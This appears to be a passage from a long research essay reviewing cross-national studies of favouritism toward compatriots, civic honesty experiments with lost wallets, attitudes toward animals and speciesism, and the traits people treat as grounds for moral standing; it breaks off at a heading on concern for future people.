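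The evidence that democracy is a cause is suggestive at best. The comparison of age groups is the main result that depends on the recoding, and it is not statistically significant with the original answers. The comparison of migrants is limited because people who leave a dictatorship may differ from those who stay. Most of the effect also concerns strangers at home. After allowing for income, education and similar traits, neither comparison shows a clear link between democracy and how people divide money between compatriots and foreigners. Living in a democracy may teach people to treat their fellow citizens alike without making them care more about foreigners.

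### Cooperation with foreigners

In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021) studied favouritism towards compatriots with a game instead of a survey question. They recruited 18,411 people online to play a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do best together if both cooperate but each does better individually by holding back. Each player started with ten units, each worth two and a half minutes' pay at their country's average wage, and chose how many to give to a partner. The researchers doubled every unit given, so if both players gave everything, both would finish with twenty.

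Each player made twelve decisions, each with a different partner. Four partners were compatriots, four were foreigners and four were of unstated nationality. In all 42 nations, players gave more to compatriots than to the others, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. The difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. It arose because players treated compatriots better, not because they treated foreigners worse than people of unstated nationality.

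Nations differed very little in this favouritism. The standard deviation was 0.13 between nations and 1.25 within them, so differences between nations account for only about 1 per cent of the variance. Overall generosity varied more. Japanese players gave away 34 per cent of their units on average, and Bolivian players 49 per cent. A foreigner would therefore receive more from a typical Bolivian player than from a typical Japanese one, although both favoured their compatriots to almost the same small degree.

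Romano and colleagues also tested two of the worries about the universalism survey. In Brazil, India and Poland, they randomly assigned some people to play for real money, and these people favoured their compatriots as much as those playing for imaginary money did. But each decision involved at most 25 minutes' wages, so this is weak evidence about choices involving larger sums. In half of the decisions, players knew that the researchers would publish their choices online under a nickname. They gave slightly more in these decisions, but to compatriots and others alike, so the gap between the two did not change. Publishing choices under a nickname creates only mild social pressure, but the result suggests that wanting to look good affects people's generosity more than it affects their universalism.

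In both the game and the survey, people favour their compatriots almost everywhere, and most of the variation is within countries. The results match less closely on which countries stand out. China has the lowest universalism score and one of the strongest biases towards compatriots in the game, but Canada and Australia also show strong biases despite middling universalism scores. Across the 33 countries in both studies, the rank correlation between composite universalism and favouritism in the game is about −0.27, which is in the expected direction but could be due to chance.

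The studies also conflict over the causes. Romano and colleagues found no link between favouritism and the intensity of kinship, the rule of law or historical exposure to the Western Church. Kinship may matter more when people choose between relatives and strangers, a choice the game did not include. Unlike the survey's respondents, the players belonged to online panels, whose members in poorer countries may be unusually educated and cosmopolitan.

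The game has a limitation too, since some of the bias may reflect trust rather than concern. Players expected compatriots to give them more, and those with higher expectations of compatriots favoured them more. In the $1,000 task, by contrast, recipients can't give anything back.

### Lost wallets

*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) tested what people do when they don't know that anyone is watching, which neither of the previous two studies shows. The researchers handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. A research assistant gave each one to an employee at the counter of a bank, hotel, museum, post office, police station or similar place, claimed to have found it in the street, and left in a hurry. The wallets were transparent cases containing a key, a grocery list and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also held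 the local equivalent of $13.45. The researchers counted how many employees emailed the owner within 100 days.

Employees reported 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with it. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15, and the reporting rate rose to 72 per cent. People seem to expect strangers to behave worse than this. When the researchers asked 299 people to predict the American results, most expected wallets with more money to be returned less often.

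People seem to return wallets partly out of concern for the owner. In the same three countries, employees were about 9 percentage points more likely to report a wallet if it contained a key, which was valuable only to the owner. Cohn and colleagues think that people also dislike seeing themselves as thieves, which would explain why they reported wallets more often when there was money inside. Returning a wallet is therefore only partly a sign of moral concern.

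The share of lost wallets reported ranged from 14 to 76 per cent across countries, and most of this variation remained after allowing for GDP. Reporting was also more common in countries whose values emphasise moral norms that extend beyond the in-group, which is roughly what the universalism survey is meant to measure. But the two country rankings match poorly. According to the South China Morning Post, Switzerland came first for wallets, followed by other European countries including Norway, the Netherlands and Poland, while African and Asian countries generally ranked low. Switzerland is near the middle of the universalism ranking. China is last in both rankings. Morocco has the sixth-highest universalism score, but Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching project, places it with China at the bottom for wallets.

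These results may be compatible. The wallet experiment measured how well people treat strangers, but it had no in-group owner for comparison, so it couldn't show how much better they treat friends. Moroccans could treat friends and strangers equally and still report few wallets. The employees also weren't representative of their countries, and their workplaces may have had their own rules for lost property.

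Reporting by email may also mean different things in different places. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling controversies over civic honesty measurement*, repeated the experiment in China and also checked whether they could recover the wallets. Employees sent emails about as often as in the original experiment, but the researchers recovered significantly more wallets than employees had reported by email. Many employees may have kept the wallet safe and waited for the owner to come back.

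Tannenbaum, Marechal and Cohn, three of the original researchers, dispute that safekeeping is a better sign of honesty than emailing. They note that only 39 per cent of participants in the Chinese experiment thought it dishonest not to contact the owner, compared with 62 per cent in a nationally representative survey. *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty needs to consider local norms* (Hung, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that people in China report wallets for somewhat different reasons. So China's last place in reporting wallets is weaker evidence of indifference to strangers than it first appears.

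All the wallets also appeared to belong to local residents, with a common local name and a grocery list in the local language, so the results provide no evidence about how people treat foreigners. The main behavioural evidence on that question across many countries comes from a game run by Romano and colleagues, in which cooperating fully cost less than half an hour's pay.

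## Concern for animals

The studies of concern for strangers did not cover animals. Someone who splits money equally with a foreigner may still give a chicken no moral weight.

Giving humans more moral weight than animals counts as speciesism only if species itself is the reason. A person who thinks humans matter more because they can reason isn't speciesist, unless she would also favour a human who can't reason over an animal that can. Psychologists often measure speciesism with the Speciesism Scale, six statements that people rate from 1 to 7. *Speciesism and Perceptions of Animal Farming Practices as Predictors of Meat Consumption* (Northrope and Ruby, 2024) cites earlier research in which scores stayed stable over time (a correlation of 0.88 between two sittings). In that research, people with high scores were also more supportive of helping dogs rather than pigs, so the scale seems to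 also measure favouritism between animal species.

One of the six statements is "Morally, animals always count for less than humans". Someone could agree simply because animals aren't human or because she thinks they have simpler minds, so a high score is only rough evidence of speciesism in the strict sense.

### Four kinds of question

Someone might believe that pigs feel pain, think that their welfare matters, rank them far below people and still eat pork. Surveys cover all four, and it is easy to mistake an answer about one for an answer about another. In the table, the statement about pain comes from a 23-country survey summarised in Faunalytics' *Views On Animals Shaped By Cultural And Personal Factors*. *Exploring Public Support for Farmed Animal Welfare Policy and Advocacy* (Bryant, Hopwood and colleagues, 2024) analysed the statement about laws, which comes from the same survey.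 Northrope and Ruby used the other two items.

| What the question measures | Sample item |
|---|---|
| Whether animals feel | "Farm animals are able to feel pain" |
| Whether their welfare matters | "My government should pass laws to ensure that farm animals are treated well" |
| How they rank against humans | "Morally, animals always count for less than humans" |
| What the person does | Number of days a week on which she eats red meat |

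Agreeing that animals feel pain or deserve better laws costs nothing, whereas eating less meat means giving something up.

### East, West and India

Mercy For Animals, an advocacy organisation, paid for the 23-country survey and ran it online in 2021. The researchers kept 20,966 of the 28,229 people who started it, after removing those who didn't finish, failed an attention check or wrote nonsense. They put eight countries in an Eastern group and 14 in a Western one, and left Russia out as a mixed case. The survey covered eight Asian countries, so the Western group must include Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico.

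According to Faunalytics, people in the Eastern group agreed more that humans may use animals as they want. People in the Western group were less speciesist and more likely to believe that animals feel pain and emotions. Psychologists sort people's reasons for eating meat into the "4 Ns": natural, normal, necessary or nice. Agreement with these reasons varied widely within both groups and did not divide along East-West lines. Indians found eating animals harder to justify than others did, probably because of religious vegetarianism.

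Liberals were less speciesist than conservatives, equally so in both regions. Women were less speciesist than men, with a slightly larger gap in the West. Age made no meaningful difference.

People who believed more firmly that animals have feelings were less speciesist, but they also agreed more that eating animals is normal, natural and nice, especially in the East. Faunalytics suggests that people who recognise animals' suffering feel more need to justify eating them. Another explanation is that some people agree with most statements in a survey, which would link belief in animal feelings to agreement with almost any other statement, including excuses for eating meat. But that habit would also raise agreement with speciesist statements, so the link between believing in animal feelings and rejecting speciesism is probably real.

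The contrast between East and West is less certain. The researchers checked that the statements meant mostly the same thing across cultures. But when Northrope and Ruby tested the Speciesism Scale in Australia and Hong Kong, it failed the hardest condition for measurement invariance, which is that people with equal attitudes give equal answers. They therefore advise against comparing the two places' average scores, although links between speciesism and other attitudes can still be compared. Their Australian participants were on average 25 years older than those in Hong Kong and far more likely to be women, so the failure may not be due to culture.

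Faunalytics also reports the direction of the East-West difference but not its size, and the survey included no country in Africa or the Middle East. Other surveys help with both problems.

### What other surveys find

Sinclair, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *International perceptions of animals and the importance of their welfare*, surveyed 4,291 people in 14 countries, including Nigeria, Sudan and Pakistan. In most of the countries, interviewers approached people in public places. Overall, 87 per cent agreed that the welfare of farmed animals in their country was important to them, with national figures ranging from 78 per cent in Nigeria to 97 per cent in Chile. The simple average across countries is 91 per cent for the five that would count as Western, 86 per cent for the seven in Asia and 81 per cent for Nigeria and Sudan. These differences run in the same direction as in the 23-country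 survey, but they are small, and Pakistan (95 per cent) is above Britain (89 per cent).

In Bangladesh, Pakistan, Nigeria and Sudan, more people cared about the welfare of farmed animals than about that of companion animals. Sinclair and colleagues suggest that religion, daily contact with livestock and the animals' usefulness may all contribute. If usefulness is the main reason, some of this concern is for the family's livelihood and is not evidence that people grant the animals moral standing.

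*How people see animals* (Max Planck Society, 2025) reports that children and adults in 33 communities across 15 countries generally agreed that animals think and feel, though they regarded human thought as fundamentally different. People disagree more about how animals' feelings compare with humans'. *Perceptions of Farm Animal Sentience and Suffering* (Mata, Jaeger and Domingues, 2022) analysed 2018 data from 5,172 people in five countries. The table shows the percentage who agreed with or were neutral about the claim that food animals feel pain about as much as humans do, and the percentage who agreed that eating meat directly contributes to animals' suffering.

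| Country | Animals feel pain as humans do: agree | Neutral | Eating meat contributes to suffering: agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 79 | 15 | 45 |
| India | 67 | 18 | 51 |
| Russia | 63 | 24 | 35 |
| United States | 62 | 28 | 30 |
| China | 37 | 50 | 31 |

Chinese respondents stood out more for being unsure whether food animals feel pain as humans do than for denying it. Twelve per cent disagreed that they do, compared with 10 per cent of Americans and 14 per cent of Indians and Russians. About three-quarters of the Chinese respondents who took a side agreed. Sinclair and colleagues' survey asked only whether chickens can feel pain, and 91 per cent of Chinese participants agreed that they can. The United States had the lowest figure of the 14 countries, at 79 per cent.

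Both Chinese samples were fairly young, and the one in the 14-country survey was mostly graduates, so neither represents China well. But the change in wording probably explains much of the difference. Americans and Chinese gave almost the same answers when asked whether eating meat causes suffering, which doesn't fit a simple division between East and West.

### Sacred cows and unclean pigs

India stands out more clearly for cows than for animals in general. Bryant and colleagues asked how strong a personal connection people felt to different farm animals, again from 1 to 7. Indians felt more connected to cows than people in the other 22 countries did, by about 1.6 points. Within India, Hindus scored only about 0.6 points higher than non-Hindus. These estimates put non-Hindu Indians at least about a point above people elsewhere, so the attachment may have spread beyond Hinduism, which teaches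 it. The 1.6-point estimate is imprecise, though, and the true difference could be as small as half a point.

Muslims also avoid eating a particular animal, but Islam treats pigs as impure, whereas Hinduism treats cows as sacred. Avoiding an animal's meat may therefore be a sign of disgust or of reverence. In Indonesia and Malaysia, Muslims felt less connected to pigs than non-Muslims there did, by 1.8 points. In Sinclair and colleagues' survey, Pakistanis rated the importance of cattle's welfare at 6.3 out of 7 and that of pigs at 2.3, while British respondents rated both at about 6. Averages for "animals" conceal these differences, so a Pakistani with strong concern for cattle could appear no more concerned overall than someone with mild concern for every species.

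Public support for animal welfare tends to be higher in countries with stronger animal welfare laws. World Animal Protection, another advocacy organisation, grades countries' farm-animal laws from A to G. Bryant and colleagues found that each step down in grade was associated with 0.14 points less support for farm-animal welfare on the seven-point scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.24), or 0.19 points after adjusting for age, gender, education and GDP. At 0.14 points per grade, support in a country graded B would be about half a point higher than in one graded F. For fish and other farmed aquatic animals, the association was clear only after the same adjustments.

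People in countries with weak laws have more reason to ask for new ones, so the questions should, if anything, have made this result less likely. Public opinion may lead to stronger laws, or laws may change what people think is acceptable. If laws shape opinion, whoever writes them has some influence over other people's moral circles.

### One person or one monkey

When people in Chile rated the importance of different beings' welfare, dogs scored 6.9 out of 7 and humans 6.6. Dogs also scored slightly higher than humans in Australia and Brazil. But separate ratings don't show how people would choose between a human and an animal, and presumably few of these people would let a person drown to save a dog. Some researchers therefore use dilemmas that require such a choice.

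Previous dilemmas suggested that children value animals more than adults do. Most children aged five to nine chose to save ten dogs over one human, while most adults saved one human over even 100 dogs. Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Speciesist*, tested whether this was because children care less about species or less about intelligence. They told participants a story in which a magical snowfall made some people and some monkeys very clever and left others unable to speak or plan. All could feel pain and emotion equally. Participants then imagined two sinking boats and chose which to save.

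The researchers scored each answer −1 for saving the person, 0 for being unable to decide and 1 for saving the monkey. The American study had 64 adults and 58 children, and the Spanish one had 91 adults and 94 children. The children in both studies were between six and ten years old. The table gives the average scores.

| Dilemma | US adults | US children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
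| Clever person or less clever monkey | −0.77 | 0.12 | −0.71 | −0.27 |
| Clever person or equally clever monkey | −0.62 | −0.14 | −0.60 | −0.18 |
| Less clever person or equally less clever monkey | −0.58 | 0.03 | −0.56 | −0.22 |
| Less clever person or clever monkey | −0.16 | 0.05 | −0.16 | 0.19 |
| Clever person or monkey cleverer than any human | −0.20 | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.45 |

In both countries, adults strongly preferred to save the person even when the monkey was equally clever. Their preference was about four-fifths as strong as in the realistic case, where the person was cleverer. Intelligence also mattered, since adults were much less inclined to save a less clever person if the monkey was clever. Most of their favouritism towards humans seems to come from species or something that goes with it, such as lifespan, which Caviola and colleagues did not control for. Someone might save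 the person because she has more years to lose.

Children favoured the person less than adults did in every dilemma, although one of the American differences could be due to chance. In the realistic case, children and adults differed by 1.22 standard deviations in the United States and 0.60 in Spain, which are large and medium differences by the usual standards of psychology.

The American children's average scores are close to zero in most of the dilemmas, which guessing would also produce, but guessing is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Both groups of children clearly preferred the exceptionally clever monkey, and Spanish children reliably chose the cleverer of two people or two monkeys. The researchers also excluded anyone who twice failed questions about the story or chose to save ten plates instead of a person.

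The Spanish study also asked participants to choose between one person and five monkeys. Adults were almost evenly divided when the person and the monkeys were equally clever (0.16 if all were clever and 0.01 if none were). If people simply added up the animals, a monkey would count for about a fifth of a person, and a dog would count for less than a hundredth based on the earlier dilemmas with 100 dogs. Dogs and monkeys may differ, but probably not by a factor of twenty, so these dilemmas are much better evidence of whether people favor humans or animals than of how much weight they give animals.

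The children's answers suggest that much adult speciesism is learned. A study in Poland found a similar difference between children and adults, but Poland, Spain and the United States are all Western countries. If speciesism grows with age, it might grow at different rates in places where people treat animals differently.

### Caring about animals and eating them

In the United States, a large majority of people say the welfare of farmed animals matters to them, but only about one in twenty call themselves vegetarian. Psychologists call this conflict between caring about animals and eating them the meat paradox.

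People don't necessarily eat less meat in countries where more of them express concern for animals. In Sinclair and colleagues' survey, 86.5 per cent of Americans and 85 per cent of Indians said that farmed animals' welfare was important to them. Yet Mata and colleagues report that the United States has the highest meat consumption per person in the world, while India has one of the lowest. They expected consumption to rise with incomes in Brazil, where 90 per cent of people said that welfare was important to them. Consumption was also growing in China, where 82 per cent said so. Religion, income and price probably explain far more of the difference in meat consumption between these countries than concern for animals does.

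The OECD and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization report that worldwide consumption of poultry and pork rose in 2025, while beef consumption fell because major producers had smaller herds. 3tres3's *Global meat consumption growth to slow over next decade* (2026) summarises their forecast that total meat consumption will rise 12 per cent to about 412 million tonnes by 2035, and that consumption per person will rise by 0.7 kg. Since a chicken provides far less meat than a cow, replacing beef with poultry means killing more animals.

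People who say they care about animals may not mean it, or they may mean it but give animals little weight. If one of these people controlled the future, someone who gave animals a little weight would spare them if doing so required almost no sacrifice, but someone who didn't mean it might not bother.

Eating meat does not by itself show how much weight a person gives animals. Suppose she compares what she would lose by giving it up with the harm she thinks her purchases cause. She will keep eating it if:

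her loss from giving up meat > weight she gives animals × harm she thinks she causes

A meat-eater might find giving up meat as bad as losing £10 a week. If she would pay £50 a week to avoid suffering the harm her diet does to animals, she will keep eating meat only if she gives animals less than a fifth of the weight she gives herself. If she thinks the animals live well and would pay only £5 a week to avoid that harm, she will keep eating meat even if she gives them equal weight.

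Many people seem to think that they cause animals little harm. In the five-country survey, 62 per cent of Americans agreed that food animals feel pain as humans do, but only 30 per cent agreed that eating meat directly contributes to animals' suffering. At least 32 per cent must therefore have accepted the first claim but not the second. The same calculation gives at least 34 per cent in Brazil and 28 per cent in Russia. These people can sincerely care about animals and see nothing wrong with eating meat.

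Some people may also object to animal suffering but not to killing animals. In three studies with 472 participants, *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* (2025) found that people judged torturing an animal to be worse than killing it, but for humans the difference was much smaller or reversed. Someone with this view can want better conditions on farms without wanting fewer farms, and most surveys ask about welfare rather than slaughter.

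Ignorance about factory farming is only part of the explanation. Bryant and colleagues asked people what percentage of their country's farm animals lived on large industrial farms. In 18 of the 21 countries with comparable data, the average guess was too low, if the share of laying hens in cages is a fair guide to farming as a whole. But the average guess was at least 50 per cent in every country, so most people seem to know that industrial farming is common.

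Some people eat meat even though they think it contributes to animals' suffering. Mata and colleagues report that about 70 per cent of Indians eat meat, and 51 per cent of their Indian respondents thought that doing so contributes to animals' suffering. If both figures described the same population, at least 21 per cent of Indians would eat meat while believing this. The respondents lived mainly in and around cities, so the real figure may be different.

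Some evidence suggests that people exaggerate their concern for animals. In Bangladesh, 82 per cent of people said that farmed animals' welfare was important to them, but only 53 per cent said they would pay more for kinder products if they could afford to. The two figures were much closer in most of the other countries, though it is also easy to say one would pay more. Northrope and Ruby mention a study of British, Italian and Swedish shoppers in which most considered animal welfare very important but fewer than half always thought about it when buying meat.

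Still, people profess concern for animals even with no interviewer to please. Nearly nine in ten of Sinclair and colleagues' British and American participants, who answered online, said that farmed animals' welfare mattered to them. People's attitudes also partly match their diets. Among Northrope and Ruby's Australian participants, speciesism predicted how often people ate red meat, poultry and fish, and whether they planned to cut down. In Hong Kong, speciesism and beliefs about farming predicted only some of these outcomes. The participants reported their own diets, and many of the Australians were already vegetarian or eating less meat, so the link may be weaker in the general public.

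People also avoid learning about farming, which suggests they care about animals. *An Investigation of Meat Eating in Samples from Australia and Germany* measured this with statements such as "I try not to think about what goes on in slaughterhouses". Northrope and Ruby cite earlier research in which people said they didn't want to know more about how humans use animals, because it would upset them and make it harder to keep eating meat. Some of this may be squeamishness, since people also avoid watching surgery. But worrying that the facts would make it harder to eat meat suggests at least some moral concern.

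Overall, the evidence fits sincere but limited concern for animals better than empty talk. Many people are also unsure that their own meals do any harm. It is unclear how limited the concern is, because eating animals may itself reduce it. In *Minding some animals but not others*, Ioannidou found that vegetarians and pescatarians (who eat fish but not meat) judged dairy cows differently from beef cows, and laying hens differently from chickens raised for meat, in ways that suited their own diets. If people adjust their moral views to fit what they eat, their current views may understate the weight they would give animals if giving up meat required no sacrifice.

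## What people across cultures think gives a being moral standing

Most surveys of moral concern ask about particular beings, such as refugees, cattle or bees, but two people can give the same answers for different reasons. One woman might include dogs, cows and chickens because she grew up with them. Her neighbour might include them because he thinks they can suffer, and he would add any other creature he believed could suffer. If biologists found an unknown animal on the seabed, he could decide whether it mattered once he knew whether it could suffer, but she couldn't decide from her list. This difference would be important if a controller's values lasted for a long time, because many of the beings affected might be kinds nobody has met yet.

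People often can't state the rule they follow, so researchers have to infer it. They can ask people to rate many beings and see which perceived trait best predicts the moral standing people give them. They can also invent beings that differ in only one trait, which gives better evidence that the trait itself affects people's judgments.

### Five possible rules

Singer grants moral standing to any sentient being, meaning any being that can feel pleasure or pain. Sebo (2022) writes in *Moral Circle Explosion* that many Western philosophers used to think only rational agents had moral standing, and that many now base it on sentience instead.

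Basing moral standing on agency is closer to the older view. Kant based standing on autonomy, the capacity to choose one's own ends by reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists later versions based on self-awareness, plans for the future or the ability to value things.

Under a likeness rule, beings matter more if they resemble humans in body, mind or behaviour. The simplest version includes all humans and nothing else. Caviola and colleagues distinguish likeness, which concerns who a being is, from agency, which concerns what it can do.

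A relationship rule bases a being's moral standing on its ties with others. On this view, a child's tie to its mother gives the child standing, as well as giving her an extra reason to save it. The philosopher Nel Noddings adds that the being must be able to respond to care in some way, so a person's attachment to an armchair does not give the armchair standing.

Under a sacredness rule, something matters because it is holy, whether or not it can feel.

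| Rule | Insect | Infant | River | Clever system without feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience | Only if it can feel | Yes | No | No |
| Agency | Not if reasoning is required | Not yet | No | Yes, if it has goals of its own |
| Likeness | Very little | Yes | No | Depends on which likeness counts |
| Relationship | Rarely | Yes, if someone cares for it | Only if ties needn't be mutual | Only if people form ties with it |
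| Sacredness | Where people hold it sacred | Where people hold human life sacred | Where people hold it sacred | Probably not |

Infants are a problem for the agency rule because they can't yet reason. Some philosophers therefore also count the potential to reason. Critics reply that a potential American president has no right to command the army, so a potential reasoner needn't have a reasoner's standing. Counting potential also leaves out people with severe, permanent cognitive impairments who have never been able to reason. The Stanford entry concludes that no existing theory fully explains why all these people should have the highest standing when most animals don't.

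The sentience rule gives infants moral standing but excludes a clever system that feels nothing. The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks this exclusion could be a mistake. He imagines a scientist who captures a robot from an alien civilisation whose members have goals and plans but no feelings. The robot's mother begs the scientist not to dissect it, and Kagan thinks going ahead would be horrendous. But the begging may be much of what makes the story persuasive, since it is hard to imagine a pleading mother who feels nothing.

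People may also protect a river without granting it moral standing, just as Kant opposed cruelty to animals without granting them standing. A community might forbid polluting a sacred river because it believes pollution insults a god, or because it believes pollution wrongs the river itself. The community grants the river standing only in the second case. *The moral significance of protecting environmental and cultural objects* observes that theorists have tended to assume an act is morally significant only if it affects a sentient being's interests. Surveys built on that assumption would miss people who think a river can be wronged.

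People who accept the sentience rule still have to decide whether insects feel anything and how much feeling is enough. Sentience and intelligence both come in degrees, so a theory has to justify a cut-off as well as a trait, according to *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*. The theory could give every being above the cut-off the same standing, or it could let standing rise with the trait. But if standing rises with intelligence, cleverer people will have a stronger right not to be killed.

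The rules can also be combined. Sebo considers the possibility that people owe different sets of duties to rational beings, sentient beings and living things, and further duties to those they have relationships with.

### Sentience in six countries

A popular theory in psychology is that people base moral standing mainly on perceived sentience, but earlier evidence was mixed and came mostly from the West. Jaeger and Bosten (2026), in *The Relation Between Attributions of Mental Capacities and Moral Standing*, tested the theory with 1,255 people aged 18 to 74 in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines. They compared the moral standing participants gave various entities with the mental capacities participants thought those entities had, including sentience and agency (the capacity to navigate the world and social relationships). In every country, perceived sentience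 was the capacity most strongly linked to moral standing.

This is good evidence that the link isn't unique to the West, since the six countries differ widely in religion and wealth. But the sample averages only about 209 people per country, and all came from Toloka, a website similar to Mechanical Turk. In Nigeria and India, Toloka users are probably younger and better educated than average. Like the students in the moral expansiveness studies, they may also make the countries look more alike than they are.

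Ratings can't easily separate sentience from agency, because people tend to think that animals that feel more also think more. *Animal Images Database*, which presents 120 photographs for researchers, cites experiments that varied the two separately. Sentience and agency each made people more likely to judge an animal worthy of moral consideration. The link might also run the other way, since people who already love an animal may be quicker to credit it with feelings.

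Other studies suggest that most people don't base moral standing on sentience alone. *The perceived role of consciousness in moral status attributions*, a study of 1,493 people, found that they strongly associated consciousness with moral status but treated it as neither necessary nor sufficient. *Humans first* (Caviola et al., 2022), which reports six studies with 2,217 participants, found that most people put humans ahead of animals even when the animals had equal or greater mental capacities. Resemblance to humans also affects concern for machines, according to *Features of moral consideration for artificial intelligences*. Sentience may therefore better explain whether people give a being any moral standing than how much weight they give it.

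Beliefs about minds also seem better at predicting which animals people care about than which people care about animals. Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, asked 959 American meat-eaters to rate animals' mental capacities, including pain, memory and planning, and to say how wrong it would be to eat the animals. Each person rated eight of 32 kinds of animal, which ranged from gorillas to houseflies. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.83 across the animals but only 0.24 across the participants. In terms of variance:

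across animals: 0.83² ≈ 69 per cent

across participants: 0.24² ≈ 6 per cent

Part of this gap arises because averaging hundreds of answers about each animal removes most of the noise. Still, a person who sees rich minds in animals generally may be only slightly more reluctant than others to eat them.

### What people believe about animal minds

If people follow a sentience rule, their moral circles depend on which beings they think can feel. *Children and adults across 15 countries believe in human uniqueness of mind* (Neldner, Maurits and colleagues, 2026) is the study of 33 communities that the Max Planck Society summarised. It covered 1,025 children and adolescents and 190 adults, in places ranging from German cities to forager camps in Namibia and the Republic of the Congo. Local interviewers, speaking local languages, asked whether animals have thoughts and whether they have feelings.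 They then asked anyone who said yes whether animals think or feel as humans do.

The table shows the study's estimates for a child of nearly 11, the average age.

| Answer | Thoughts | Feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Animals have them | 88% | 97% |
| They are like humans' | 9% | 65% |
| They are partly like humans' | 13% | 18% |
| They are different from humans' | 78% | 17% |

Adults disagreed more about whether animals' feelings resemble humans' than about whether their thoughts do. In 11 communities, adults were more likely to call animals' feelings similar to humans' than different, and in 10 the reverse was true. Across communities, the estimated chance that a child of average age would say animals have feelings ranged from 43 to 99 per cent, and the chance that the child would say animals have thoughts ranged from 24 to 99 per cent.

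The adult results are less certain than the children's. The study included fewer than six adults per community on average, and the statistical model pulls each community's estimate towards the overall pattern, which is sensible for small samples but makes communities look more alike than their raw answers would. The researchers who classified the answers also agreed less about whether people saw animals' minds as human-like (0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about whether people thought animals had thoughts or feelings at all (0.95).

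"Feelings" may not mean the same thing everywhere, either. Weisman, Legare and colleagues (2021), in *Similarities and differences in concepts of mental life among adults and children*, asked 1,404 people in five countries questions such as whether beetles get hungry or feel love. According to Neldner and colleagues' summary, people in China, Thailand and the United States distinguished between experiences of the body (such as pain), the heart (such as social emotions) and the mind (such as memory). In Ghana and Vanuatu, experiences of the heart didn't form a separate group. Someone who says that animals' feelings differ from humans' might therefore mean that animals don't feel shame, while accepting that they feel pain.

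Neldner and colleagues acknowledge another limitation in that they asked about "animals" in general. People probably thought of dogs or cows more often than ants, so the near-universal agreement that animals feel is weak evidence that people think insects do.

### One rule, different circles

Sebo thinks people have drawn the moral circle too narrowly, partly because they set the requirements for moral standing too high and partly because they underestimated which beings meet them. Correcting the second mistake widens the circle without changing the requirements.

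Suppose two people weight a being's interests by the chance that it can suffer, and agree that a bee's suffering, if it exists, is as bad as a chicken's. Both put the chance that chickens can suffer at 90 per cent, but one puts the chance for bees at 50 per cent and the other at 1 per cent. They must choose between sparing 100 chickens and sparing 1,000 bees.

100 chickens, for both people: 100 × 0.90 = 90

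1,000 bees, for the first person: 1,000 × 0.50 = 500

1,000 bees, for the second person: 1,000 × 0.01 = 10

The first person spares the bees and the second spares the chickens, although both follow the same moral rule. Because insects vastly outnumber larger animals, a disagreement about whether insects feel could affect far more beings than a disagreement about all mammals and birds.

Countries differ in such beliefs. Brazilians, for example, were much more likely than Chinese respondents to agree that food animals feel pain as humans do. Yet *Imagining Others' Minds* cites a study in which adults in China and India were more inclined than Americans to attribute human traits to non-humans. A general readiness to see minds in non-humans evidently doesn't determine what people believe about food animals.

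### Denying minds to useful animals

People may also adjust their beliefs about minds to suit what they want to do. If so, a rule based on sentience would give the least protection to the beings that are most profitable to use. In *Don't mind meat?* (2012), Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues found that participants attributed less mind to animals they considered suitable for eating. Participants also attributed less mind to animals when reminded that meat involves suffering, and when they expected to eat meat soon.

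Jacobs and colleagues repeated the first two studies with their American meat-eaters. Each participant saw pictures of a cow and a lamb, and read in the captions that one would move to another paddock and graze with others, while the other would be slaughtered and sold as meat. Participants then rated each animal on 15 capacities, including pain, joy and planning, on a seven-point scale. The grazing animal averaged 4.81 and the one bound for slaughter 4.66.

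This difference is small, though very unlikely to be due to chance. The reported effect size of 0.30 is relative to how much the gap between the two ratings varied from person to person. The ratings themselves had a standard deviation of about 1, and the difference is only about 0.15 of that. The experiment also had no neutral caption, so the difference may arise partly because reading about an animal grazing with companions led people to think about its mental life and attribute more mind to it. The study of people who were about to eat meat is a more direct test, but Jacobs and colleagues did not repeat it.

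The link between edibility and mind is also hard to interpret. Across the 32 kinds of animal, people gave lower ratings for mental capacity to those they were more willing to eat (a correlation of −0.45). But participants who were more willing to eat animals gave them about the same ratings as other participants did (a correlation of −0.06). The link across animals might arise because people deny minds to animals they eat, or because they avoid eating animals that they think have rich minds. The choice of animals matters too, since Jacobs and colleagues mention another study, using mostly mammals and birds, that found no such link.

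Some of Neldner and colleagues' findings also count against a strong version of the theory. Rural adults probably depend on livestock more directly than city dwellers do, so they should have more reason to play down animals' minds. Yet an estimated 57 per cent of them regarded animals' thoughts as different from humans', compared with 80 per cent of urban adults, and they were more likely to consider animals' feelings human-like. This comparison isn't decisive, because city dwellers eat meat too and rural people may simply know animals better. The pattern was partly reversed among children, as urban children were more likely to say that animals have thoughts and feelings at all.

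People everywhere were also readier to grant animals feelings than thoughts. If moral standing depends mostly on sentience, denying that animals feel would be a better excuse for using them than denying that they think. The widespread belief that animals think differently from humans may be convenient, but it is also a reasonable conclusion from watching them. People can also sometimes live with the conflict between caring about animals and using them. Neldner and colleagues cite research in which some South Koreans approved of keeping dogs as pets but opposed a ban on eating dog meat.

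Motivated denial therefore seems to be real among Western meat-eaters but too weak to explain most of what people believe about animals. The effect could be larger for people with more at stake than the participants, whose answers had no consequences for them. Jacobs and colleagues also report a lack of data from other cultures, so it is unclear how far the effect extends beyond the West. They noticed that the Australians in the original study seemed to find kangaroos more edible than their own American participants did. If people see simpler minds in animals they are willing to eat, Australians should also rate kangaroos' minds as simpler than Americans do.

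## Concern for future people

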